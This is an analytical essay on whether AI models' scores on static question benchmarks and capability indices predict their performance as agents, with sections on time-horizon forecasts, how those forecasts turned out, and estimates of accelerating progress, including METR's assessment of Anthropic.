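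Saturation narrows the gaps between scores and makes their order less reliable. A model that answers 95% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly has a 95% margin of error of about three points, while the best models are one or two points apart. Gupta and colleagues used only 150 of the questions, where a model at 90% has a margin of about five points. If chance decides part of the ranking, that part will not correlate with scores on any agent test. The correlation of 0.59 they found would probably be higher with a harder and longer set of science questions.

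Neither group of studies gives an accurate correlation for models of similar age. Epoch AI's median is probably too high because its models span a range of release dates. Qin and colleagues' results are too low to describe models in general. Li and colleagues' ten models come closest to a fair comparison, but ten is too few to tell whether the correlation is weak or fairly strong.

### Correlating an index with its own parts

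Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between the ECI and the benchmarks in its matrix, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 with a median of 0.90. Some correlation is inevitable because the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs, so these figures are weaker evidence for a single index than they appear. For comparison, the plain average of 15 uncorrelated tests has a correlation of 1/√15, or 0.26, with each of them.

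If all 15 tests had the same spread and every pair had a correlation of 0.73, each test would have a correlation of about 0.86 with the average of all 15 and about 0.84 with the average of the other 14. The circularity of including a test in the average it is compared with would therefore add only about 0.02. The ECI is more complicated than a plain average, but this calculation suggests that its median correlation of 0.90 mostly reflects the agreement between the benchmarks, along with the effect of release dates.

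The contents of the index are a bigger problem for comparing question-answering with agent work. The ECI includes agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, so part of its correlation with another agent benchmark is between one agent test and another. An index built only from static benchmarks would give a cleaner comparison.

### A second dimension

Any variation in how models rank as agents that a general score doesn't explain might be noise or a consistent difference between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such a difference. It uses the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The analysis fills in each missing score from five similar models and then extracts principal components.

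The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath. This is a general-capability dimension like the one Ruan and colleagues found, but theirs explained 80% of the variation, probably in large part because their benchmarks were simpler and more alike.

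Epoch AI tested whether the other components were real by comparing their sizes with those of components from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
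| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it does well on the tests with positive weights and badly on those with negative weights. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a test's squared weight is its share of the component. The four agent tests make up 54%, the two vision tests 20% and FrontierMath 7%. None of the four agent tests is among the twelve benchmarks that make up most of the first component, so their results may have had little influence on what counts as general capability in this analysis.

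The author first described the pattern as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague summarized it as "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 the lowest.

A model with a lower score on the second component can still be the better agent. METR estimates that GPT-5's time horizon is well over twice as long as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the third-highest score on that component. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so the second one describes a model's strengths and weaknesses after accounting for general capability. GPT-5 had so much more general capability that it could be weak at agent work for its level and still outperform an older Claude model. An index that captures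 only the general dimension would underestimate Claude models on these agent tasks and overestimate GPT-5.

The second component is only borderline significant, and the way Epoch AI filled in missing scores could have strengthened it. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, filling its gaps with their scores makes Claude models look more alike. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, which makes it less likely to be an accident. In its explanation of the index, Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

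### One ability or many

An Epoch AI analysis offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate and each requires its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

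Both the deep and the contingent world would produce high correlations between question-answering and agent scores. If a company stopped training its models for agent work and put all its effort into science questions, its agent scores would keep rising along with its science scores in a deep world. In a contingent world, they would stall and the correlation would weaken.

In AI, skills have sometimes transferred between tasks and sometimes not. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but couldn't do anything else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. The author considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training environments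 for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since it would be less necessary if skills transferred easily. Even this is inconclusive, because the training could also transfer well.

Qin and colleagues provide some evidence that agent skills need their own training data. On their software questions, the base model Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than the slightly smaller SmolLM3-3B, and GLM-4.5-Air scored 20% higher than Llama 4 Scout, which is about the same size. The researchers attribute the gaps mainly to whether the developers had prepared the training data with agents in mind. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training data, so Qwen3-4B could simply be a better model overall.

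A cleaner test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, and check whether scores rise with general capability. But the author points out that outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly may also get more attention, which would make skills look less correlated than they are.

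### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI's domain-specific indices show similar differences between newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index, but Fable leads it by 167 to 164 on the software index. A software company choosing between Astra and Fable by ECI would therefore pick the model with the lower software score.

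These differences are small. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points amount to about eleven weeks of progress. Its 90% intervals for earlier models are often about three points wide. OpenAI's o3, for example, has an ECI of about 147 with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the newest models' scores are no more precise, the order of Astra and Fable on any one index could be partly due to chance.

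Still, a Claude model is again relatively strong at software and an OpenAI model at mathematics. Neither model was in the earlier analysis, whose newest models included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so this is some evidence that the companies' models differ in a lasting way. It is weaker evidence of a difference between agent and question-answering performance, because software benchmarks include short coding problems as well as agent tasks.

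Other general indices don't show clearly which of the two models is better. Artificial Analysis lists both at 53 on its Intelligence Index, while Google DeepMind's table had Astra well ahead, presumably because it used a different version of the index. Despite the tie, Artificial Analysis scores Fable slightly higher than Astra in finance (56 to 55) and law (60 to 59), with a larger lead in health (58 to 52).

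## Predicting agent performance from index scores

Analysts who correlate existing scores can try several samples and statistics before choosing which to report, but they have much less freedom to do this when they publish a forecast before the result is known. Since 2025, researchers and bloggers have used chat ratings and benchmark indices to forecast how well models would do as agents, and enough time has passed to check many of the forecasts.

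### From release date to chat rating to agent score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) made one of the most thorough attempts, comparing six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark at a future date. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly to the scores, using either release date or training compute as the predictor. The other four first fit a straight line that predicts the general ability of the best models from date or compute, then an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score from that ability. They measure ability by either Chatbot Arena Elo rating or the first principal component of benchmark scores.

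To compare the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. It covers only models that scored at least as well as every earlier one.

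| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The first principal component did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their real forecasts because almost every public model has an Arena rating. Few models set records, so the differences between methods are noisy, and some test periods lasted only two months.

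All six benchmarks in this comparison, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, consist of prompts that a model answers in one reply. The exercise therefore tested whether the method could forecast question-answering performance, and nobody had yet tested it on agents.

The chosen method also depends less on Elo than it seems to. If the best rating at date d is c × d + k, and the benchmark score is σ(e × rating + f), then the forecast is

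score = σ(e × c × d + e × k + f),

which is still an S-shaped curve in time. Elo only helps to set how steep the curve is and where it lies. A correct forecast would show that agent scores rose at the expected pace, but not that the higher-rated of two models released in the same month is the better agent.

### How the forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they tested 17 models using a simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor. METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight models.

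Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Its Elo rating is the same either way, so predicting an agent score from a rating requires an assumption about elicitation. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. The weak-elicitation forecast for the best model of 2026 was lower than the 62.2% Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already achieved. On Cybench the two forecasts were much closer, 55% and 66%, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it.

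The SWE-bench Verified results below are developers' own scores, collected in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026). The RE-Bench results are from Google DeepMind.

| Forecast from February 2025 | Central forecast | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, strong elicitation | 87% | | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%) |
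| RE-Bench in January 2026 | 0.73 | | 1.04 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Date of expert level (1.0) on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were good. The best score in January 2026 was six points below the forecast, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest, and a model passed 90% about a month after the central forecast date. These scores can't be used to check the 54% forecast, which was for a simple scaffold, because developers use stronger ones.

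Models reached expert level on RE-Bench about 13 months earlier than the central forecast. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at 1.67, the average of the highest scores its creators thought achievable. An S-shaped curve with that ceiling, passing through 0.73 in January 2026 and 1.0 in December, would reach Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 in early 2027 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 around the end of 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, almost two years before the curve would reach its score.

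Part of this difference comes from elicitation. METR had put little effort into it for the scores used in the forecast, whereas Google DeepMind mostly kept the best of many runs. The researchers had also warned that progress might be faster than they expected, because their data came mostly from models that predated OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before each answer. The outcome was inside their 95% interval, but that interval spanned almost eight years, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

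Of the two forecasts of agent performance based on chat ratings, one was slightly too high and the other much too low. If agent performance had been falling behind chat ratings, the forecasts should have been too high.

### Time horizons predicted from the ECI

The ECI allows a more direct test, because it gives each model its own prediction. Ho and colleagues took the models with a METR time horizon, fitted a line to a random 60% of them and checked it on the rest. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes and capability C on the index's original scale, is

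horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

GPT-4 has a capability (C) of 1.60 on this scale, which gives a predicted time horizon of 3.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of about four. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives about three hours, compared with METR's original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. The predicted horizon doubles whenever C rises by log(2) / 3.69, or 0.19. That is about 4.5 points on the published ECI scale, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five points per doubling for the time of the index's launch.

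For the models held back from the fit, R² was 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone reached 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon. This is probably due to a small sample, since fixing software bugs should be related to METR's software tasks. With newer data, Donahue found a typical error of 40% when predicting horizons from SWE-bench Verified and 33% from GPQA Diamond. So GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, predicted autonomous software work about as well as SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark. Much of this predictive power comes from scores and horizons both rising over time, as in any comparison across several years of models.

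In December 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the horizons of three new models. Mordi, a writer for the website Aigazine, reports the predictions and an R² of 0.92. Dan (2025), in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, gives the same three predictions. The table compares the predictions with METR's estimates. The residual is log₂(measured / predicted), the number of doublings by which the measured horizon exceeds the predicted one.

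| Model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | +0.9 |

The model predicted to have the longest time horizon had the shortest when measured. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon was nearly one doubling longer than its ECI score predicted. Since each doubling corresponds to five ECI points, it performed on METR's tasks like a model with an ECI about 4.5 points higher, which is roughly four months of progress at the recent pace.

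Errors of this size are compatible with an R² of 0.92. The horizons of the 19 models in Donahue's data, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, have a standard deviation of 2.4 doublings. If the horizons of Epoch AI's models varied as much, the typical error would be 2.4 × √(1 − 0.92), or 0.68 doublings, a factor of 1.6. An error of that size is small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but large compared with the differences between models released in the same month.

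A forecaster could have done slightly better without the index. Extrapolating from METR's original estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025, at the long-run doubling time of seven months, gives 3.2 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.4 for GPT-5.2. These predictions miss by an average of about 0.5 doublings, compared with 0.7 for the ECI predictions. Three models are too few to show that extrapolating over time is more accurate, but they provide no evidence that the index improves on it.

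METR's measurements could also be wrong. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the predicted 2.6 hours. The other two predictions are also inside METR's intervals. The index is uncertain too. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro's ECI at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling, that range alone would turn a prediction of 4.9 hours into a range of 3.5 to 9 hours.

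If the residual for Claude Opus 4.5 is real, the "Claudiness" dimension that Epoch AI found in benchmark scores might explain it, since Claude models tend to be better at agent tasks than their general capability suggests. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 beat its prediction by almost as much, since OpenAI's earlier models were at the opposite end of that dimension.

The five-point rule has been fairly accurate over longer periods. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, 16 points above GPT-5's. That implies 3.2 doublings, which would take GPT-5's horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's revised task suite to about 31 hours. Astra's reported horizon is about a work week. The two measurements come from different suites, so the close match is partly luck, but the horizon clearly kept rising with the index in 2026.

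### How one new model can change a prediction

An index score, and any prediction made from it, depends on the other models in the data. A forum post from February 2026, which Donahue cites, predicted horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR had measured them. Its author refitted the ECI's formula to ten agent and hard reasoning benchmarks, then related the resulting scores to the horizons of eight models from 2025. Opus 4.6 came out well ahead, largely because of a very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

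Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did even better on ARC-AGI-2. Adding it to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering. Anthropic had published an ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.6 but no SWE-bench Pro score, and OpenAI had done the reverse for Codex. Codex therefore moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed.

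Rearranging the ECI's formula shows why. A model's score s on benchmark b implies a capability of

C = D_b + log(s / (1 − s)) / α_b.

If the estimated difficulty D_b falls by five points, the capability implied by the score falls by the same amount. For a model with no other scores, that would halve the predicted horizon. Scores on additional benchmarks reduce this effect, but the author had only four for Opus 4.6 and three for Codex.

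METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for Codex, so the new data made a correct ranking wrong. The problem is worst in the days after a release, when the only scores available are those the developer chose to publish. Donahue reports that developers' scores average 1.1 percentage points higher than those from outside testers.

### Two predictions for Claude Mythos Preview

Donahue published a prediction for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, before METR released a result. He used an index built from developers' scores and fitted a line to 14 models released since o1. The line gave a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours.

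*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant, gave a much higher figure in May. The consultant read the index values off a graph Anthropic published and fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizons. The fit predicted horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon.

Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was too long for METR to measure reliably. The consultant had foreseen this and proposed judging the prediction by the 80% horizon instead, which METR estimated at 3 hours 6 minutes. Donahue's figure was about 13% below that estimate, and the consultant's was 77% above it.

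The consultant's follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, argues that the comparison was unfair because METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic's index score was for the version launched in April. AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, so a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. If that gap exists, Donahue's success was partly an accident, because he also used the launch version's scores. METR would have to test the launch version to find out.

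The follow-up also lowered the prediction. For the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic seems to have recalculated the whole index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The new values gave Mythos Preview predicted time horizons of 33.8 hours at 50% success and 4.6 hours at 80%. This prediction is closer to METR's measurement, but it came after METR's result.

A good fit to past models was little help in choosing between such predictions. Donahue also fitted six types of curve to all 19 models. Their R² values ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, but they predicted horizons for Mythos Preview of anywhere from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The curve with the highest R² gave the shortest horizon, and Donahue rejected it for following the old data too closely. Anthropic cautioned that few benchmarks were hard enough to determine Mythos Preview's position on the index precisely.

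The old models may distort these curves for another reason. Most of their horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, so a curve fitted to them may misrepresent how horizons grow at 10 or 20 hours.

### Choosing questions that predict agent scores

A general index weights its benchmarks to best summarise all the scores. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) instead selects individual questions by how well they predict scores on one agent benchmark. It uses results from 14 models on a pool of nearly 60,000 questions and short problems from 19 static benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and selects 100 of them for each of four agent benchmarks.

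The researchers selected some questions only because models that did well on them also did well on the agent benchmark. For the rest, they multiplied the strength of that relationship by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns of variation across the whole pool. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

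| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions that need tools and web browsing | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs described partly in images | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

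The average error across the four benchmarks was 3.8 percentage points. The error depends on how far apart the models' scores are, so a small error doesn't by itself show that the predictions are good. SWE-bench Verified has both the smallest error and the lowest correlation, probably because the models' scores on it are close together. If every model scores between 70% and 78%, guessing 74% each time is never off by more than four points.

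The rankings are more impressive, especially since nearly all the models came out within about eight months of each other, so release dates can't have inflated these correlations as much as they do in samples that go back to GPT-4. A model's single-reply answers therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about how it will rank as an agent. The weak correlations that Li and colleagues found may be due partly to how a plain average weights the questions, and not only to the lack of tools and long tasks in static benchmarks.

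The selected questions don't necessarily test the skills an agent uses. SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, but of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it, 65 test image understanding and only seven test writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of their models could already answer the coding questions, so image puzzles were better at separating strong models from weak ones. The questions are useful for prediction, but they could become unreliable if a developer improved only its models' vision. The researchers advise refreshing the set of models periodically.

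Choosing from so many questions with so few models also risks finding patterns by luck. With 13 models, roughly one unrelated question in a thousand would have a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction with the agent scores, or about 60 questions in a pool of this size. Leaving out the model being predicted protects against most of this risk, but the results still depended on small statistical choices. Song and colleagues resampled the agent tasks to account for noise in the scores, and without this step the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

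Leaving out one model is also a fairly easy test, because 11 of the 14 have a close relative in the data. When the method predicts Claude Opus 4.6, for example, its training data includes Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the chosen questions may simply identify the developer, whose models tend to have similar strengths. Leaving out all of a developer's models would show how well the method works for models from a new developer.

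That hardly matters to a company deciding which version of its own model to test in full, and the savings are large. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs about $595, while most of the static questions cost less than two cents each.

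## Trends over time: how large the lag was and whether it shrank

A model's performance on short questions can predict how it will rank as an agent, even if models reached human level much later on agentic tasks than on question answering. The length of this lag depends on which people and tasks an analyst compares.

### Months between expert answers and expert engineering

Gemini 3 Pro passed the human reference score on RE-Bench in November 2025. The table shows how much earlier models reached various human standards on question-answering tests, based on scores their developers announced.

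| Questions | Human standard | Model | Date | Months before November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 40%, a PhD student in computer science | Minerva, 50% | June 2022 | 41 |
| MMLU | 89.8%, an estimate for experts | Gemini Ultra, 90.0% | December 2023 | 23 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7%, experts with PhDs | o1, 77% | September 2024 | 14 |
| MATH | 90%, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | o1, 95% | September 2024 | 14 |
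| The Olympiad itself | Gold medal | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model | July 2025 | 4 |

The dates depend heavily on which people set the standard. MATH appears twice, and its date moves by 27 months depending on whether the standard is the PhD student or the medallist. The MMLU standard is less certain than it looks, because the benchmark's creators estimated it from high scores on real exams and used educated guesses where those were missing. Gemini Ultra only just passed it by sampling 32 answers to each question, and scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting. AISI's biology questions, on which models passed PhD-level experts at the beginning of 2024, would give a lag of about 22 months, compared with 14 for GPQA Diamond.

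Every row ends at the same RE-Bench result, so the last column falls from 41 months to 4 only because models passed the harder question tests later. The drop doesn't mean that the lag shrank.

The standard for research engineering is just as flexible. The next table starts from September 2024, when o1 passed the experts on GPQA Diamond.

| Standard for research engineering | When models reached it | Months after GPQA Diamond |
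|---|---|---|
| Beat experts on RE-Bench when both have two hours | By November 2024 | about 2 |
| Match the reference solutions on RE-Bench | November 2025 | 14 |
| Beat the best human result on Anthropic's research suite | April 2026 | 19 |
| Replace a company's research engineers | Not by September 2026 | over 24 |

Fourteen months is a reasonable central figure for the lag, since both standards come from skilled professionals. But an analyst using accurate dates could defend anything from two months to more than two years.

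### Questions, software, screens and cars on one scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, avoids some of this arbitrariness by measuring different kinds of work in the same unit. METR ran almost no new tests for it. It took published scores on nine benchmarks, estimated how long the tasks take people, and worked out which time horizon would produce each model's score. The curve is the one from its main study with an allowance for guessing, which can be written as

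p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h))).

As before, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. When a benchmark has published results for individual tasks, or separate results for easy and hard tasks, METR estimates both h and β. For the many leaderboards that publish only an overall score, METR assumes a β of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searches for the horizon that reproduces the score.

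Suppose every question on a test takes an expert ten minutes and a model gets 80% right. If guessing is impossible, the odds of success are 4 to 1, which puts the horizon 2.3 doublings above ten minutes, at about 50 minutes. If the questions have four options, the success rate corrected for lucky guesses is 73%, and the horizon drops to 32 minutes. If guessing is impossible and a model scores 95%, its horizon is five hours, although no question takes longer than ten minutes. The horizon for a nearly saturated test is therefore an extrapolation, and METR warns that such estimates can be badly wrong.

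| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own suite | roughly 50 to 200 minutes, some longer | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | | about 20 months |

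By this measure, autonomous software work did not lag behind question answering. METR's own suite had a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, which put it in the middle of a group otherwise made up of questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises.

This need not contradict the 14-month lag, because METR compares tasks that take people equally long, whereas a GPQA question is much shorter than an eight-hour engineering problem. Skilled non-experts spent a little over half an hour on a GPQA question. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, or 16 months at four months per doubling. The difference in task length could therefore account for the entire lag, without any special weakness in acting autonomously. This calculation is rough and treats non-experts' time as the length of the question.

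The estimates of human time are also rough. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he used his times on similar problems from when he was preparing for job interviews (8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard). If these times are off by a factor of two, the horizon is off by one doubling, or about four months of progress. The GPQA horizon is less reliable still because, as models approached the maximum score, they did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so human time no longer predicted which questions they would get wrong.

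Computer use did lag. Its horizon was 50 times shorter, which is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling. METR's own figure is about two years. The lag was holding steady because the horizon for computer use was growing at a similar rate to the others. But the lag may have had little to do with the length of tasks. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the model had described the right plan in detail. Inaccurate clicks don't obviously explain the poor results on WebArena, though, where models can read a web page as text.

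The time horizon for driving was falling further behind the one for software, with 0.6 doublings a year against about three. METR estimated the driving horizon from the distance that Tesla's software drives before a person takes over. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the car has an even chance of lasting k × ln(2) minutes, so an average of 100 minutes between takeovers would give a horizon of 69 minutes. The data come from surveys and drivers' apps. METR notes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may not be typical of self-driving cars in general.

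A common time scale doesn't suit every task. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results gives a time horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but that figure means little because video length has so little effect on success. METR left video out of its main comparison because a video's length was too weakly related to the difficulty of its questions.

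### The speed-up of 2024

If agents were catching up with question answering, their scores should have grown faster than the indices. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of progress changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of only mathematics problems, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

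The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at some date. They fitted each curve to the early models, predicted scores up to six months ahead, then added the next model and repeated the process. A curve that follows past results too closely does badly on this test, because it is tested on models it wasn't fitted to. The conclusions held whether the data included only record-breaking models or all the main releases.

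Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise rate.

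WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is little data for detecting a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and reinforcement learning works best. Performance on other tasks may have improved more slowly. Kinniment and colleagues found poor results on tasks that depend on judgment, which is consistent with this, but a low score in one month does not show how fast performance was improving.

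The ECI and the time horizon seem to have sped up by about the same factor. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts this at roughly double the earlier pace, which implies about 7 points a year before then. METR's time horizon used to double every seven months (1.7 times a year) and now doubles every 3.6 months (3.3 times a year). Each doubling therefore came with about 4.1 ECI points before the change and 4.2 after it. If agents had been gaining on the index, each doubling would have come with fewer points than before. The old rates cover somewhat different years, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no sign of a large shift.

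Progress on reliable agent work may have slowed. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that 80% horizons rose sharply with the first reasoning models, but after OpenAI's o3 their growth returned to roughly its earlier pace, while 50% horizons kept growing quickly. METR's formula could produce this split on its own, because improving only on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

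METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds a second, more recent speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

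The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

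Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore debate the index, but they have to rely on METR's account of the removed evidence.

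Much of the public argument is about whether the graph shows a faster trend or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. METR was able to include unreleased models, which raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make a single jump hard to defend.

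A one-time jump can easily be mistaken for a faster trend. If an index rises by 15 points a year and also jumps six points in the middle of the year, a straight line fitted to that year's evenly spaced scores has a slope of 15 + 1.5 × 6 = 24 points a year, 1.6 times the true pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. On that reading, the trend did speed up, but by a factor smaller than 1.9.

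nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, accepts the change of slope but doubts that it is new. The speed-up of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, and the industry's best score would not have sped up twice.

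Epoch AI's record scores don't settle this, because moving the starting date by two months produces or removes most of the acceleration. The best ECI rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is barely faster than the 14-point trend. But only 0.3 points of that rise had come by October. Measured from October, the rate is 18 points a year, which is 1.3 times the trend and close to METR's ratio for all developers.

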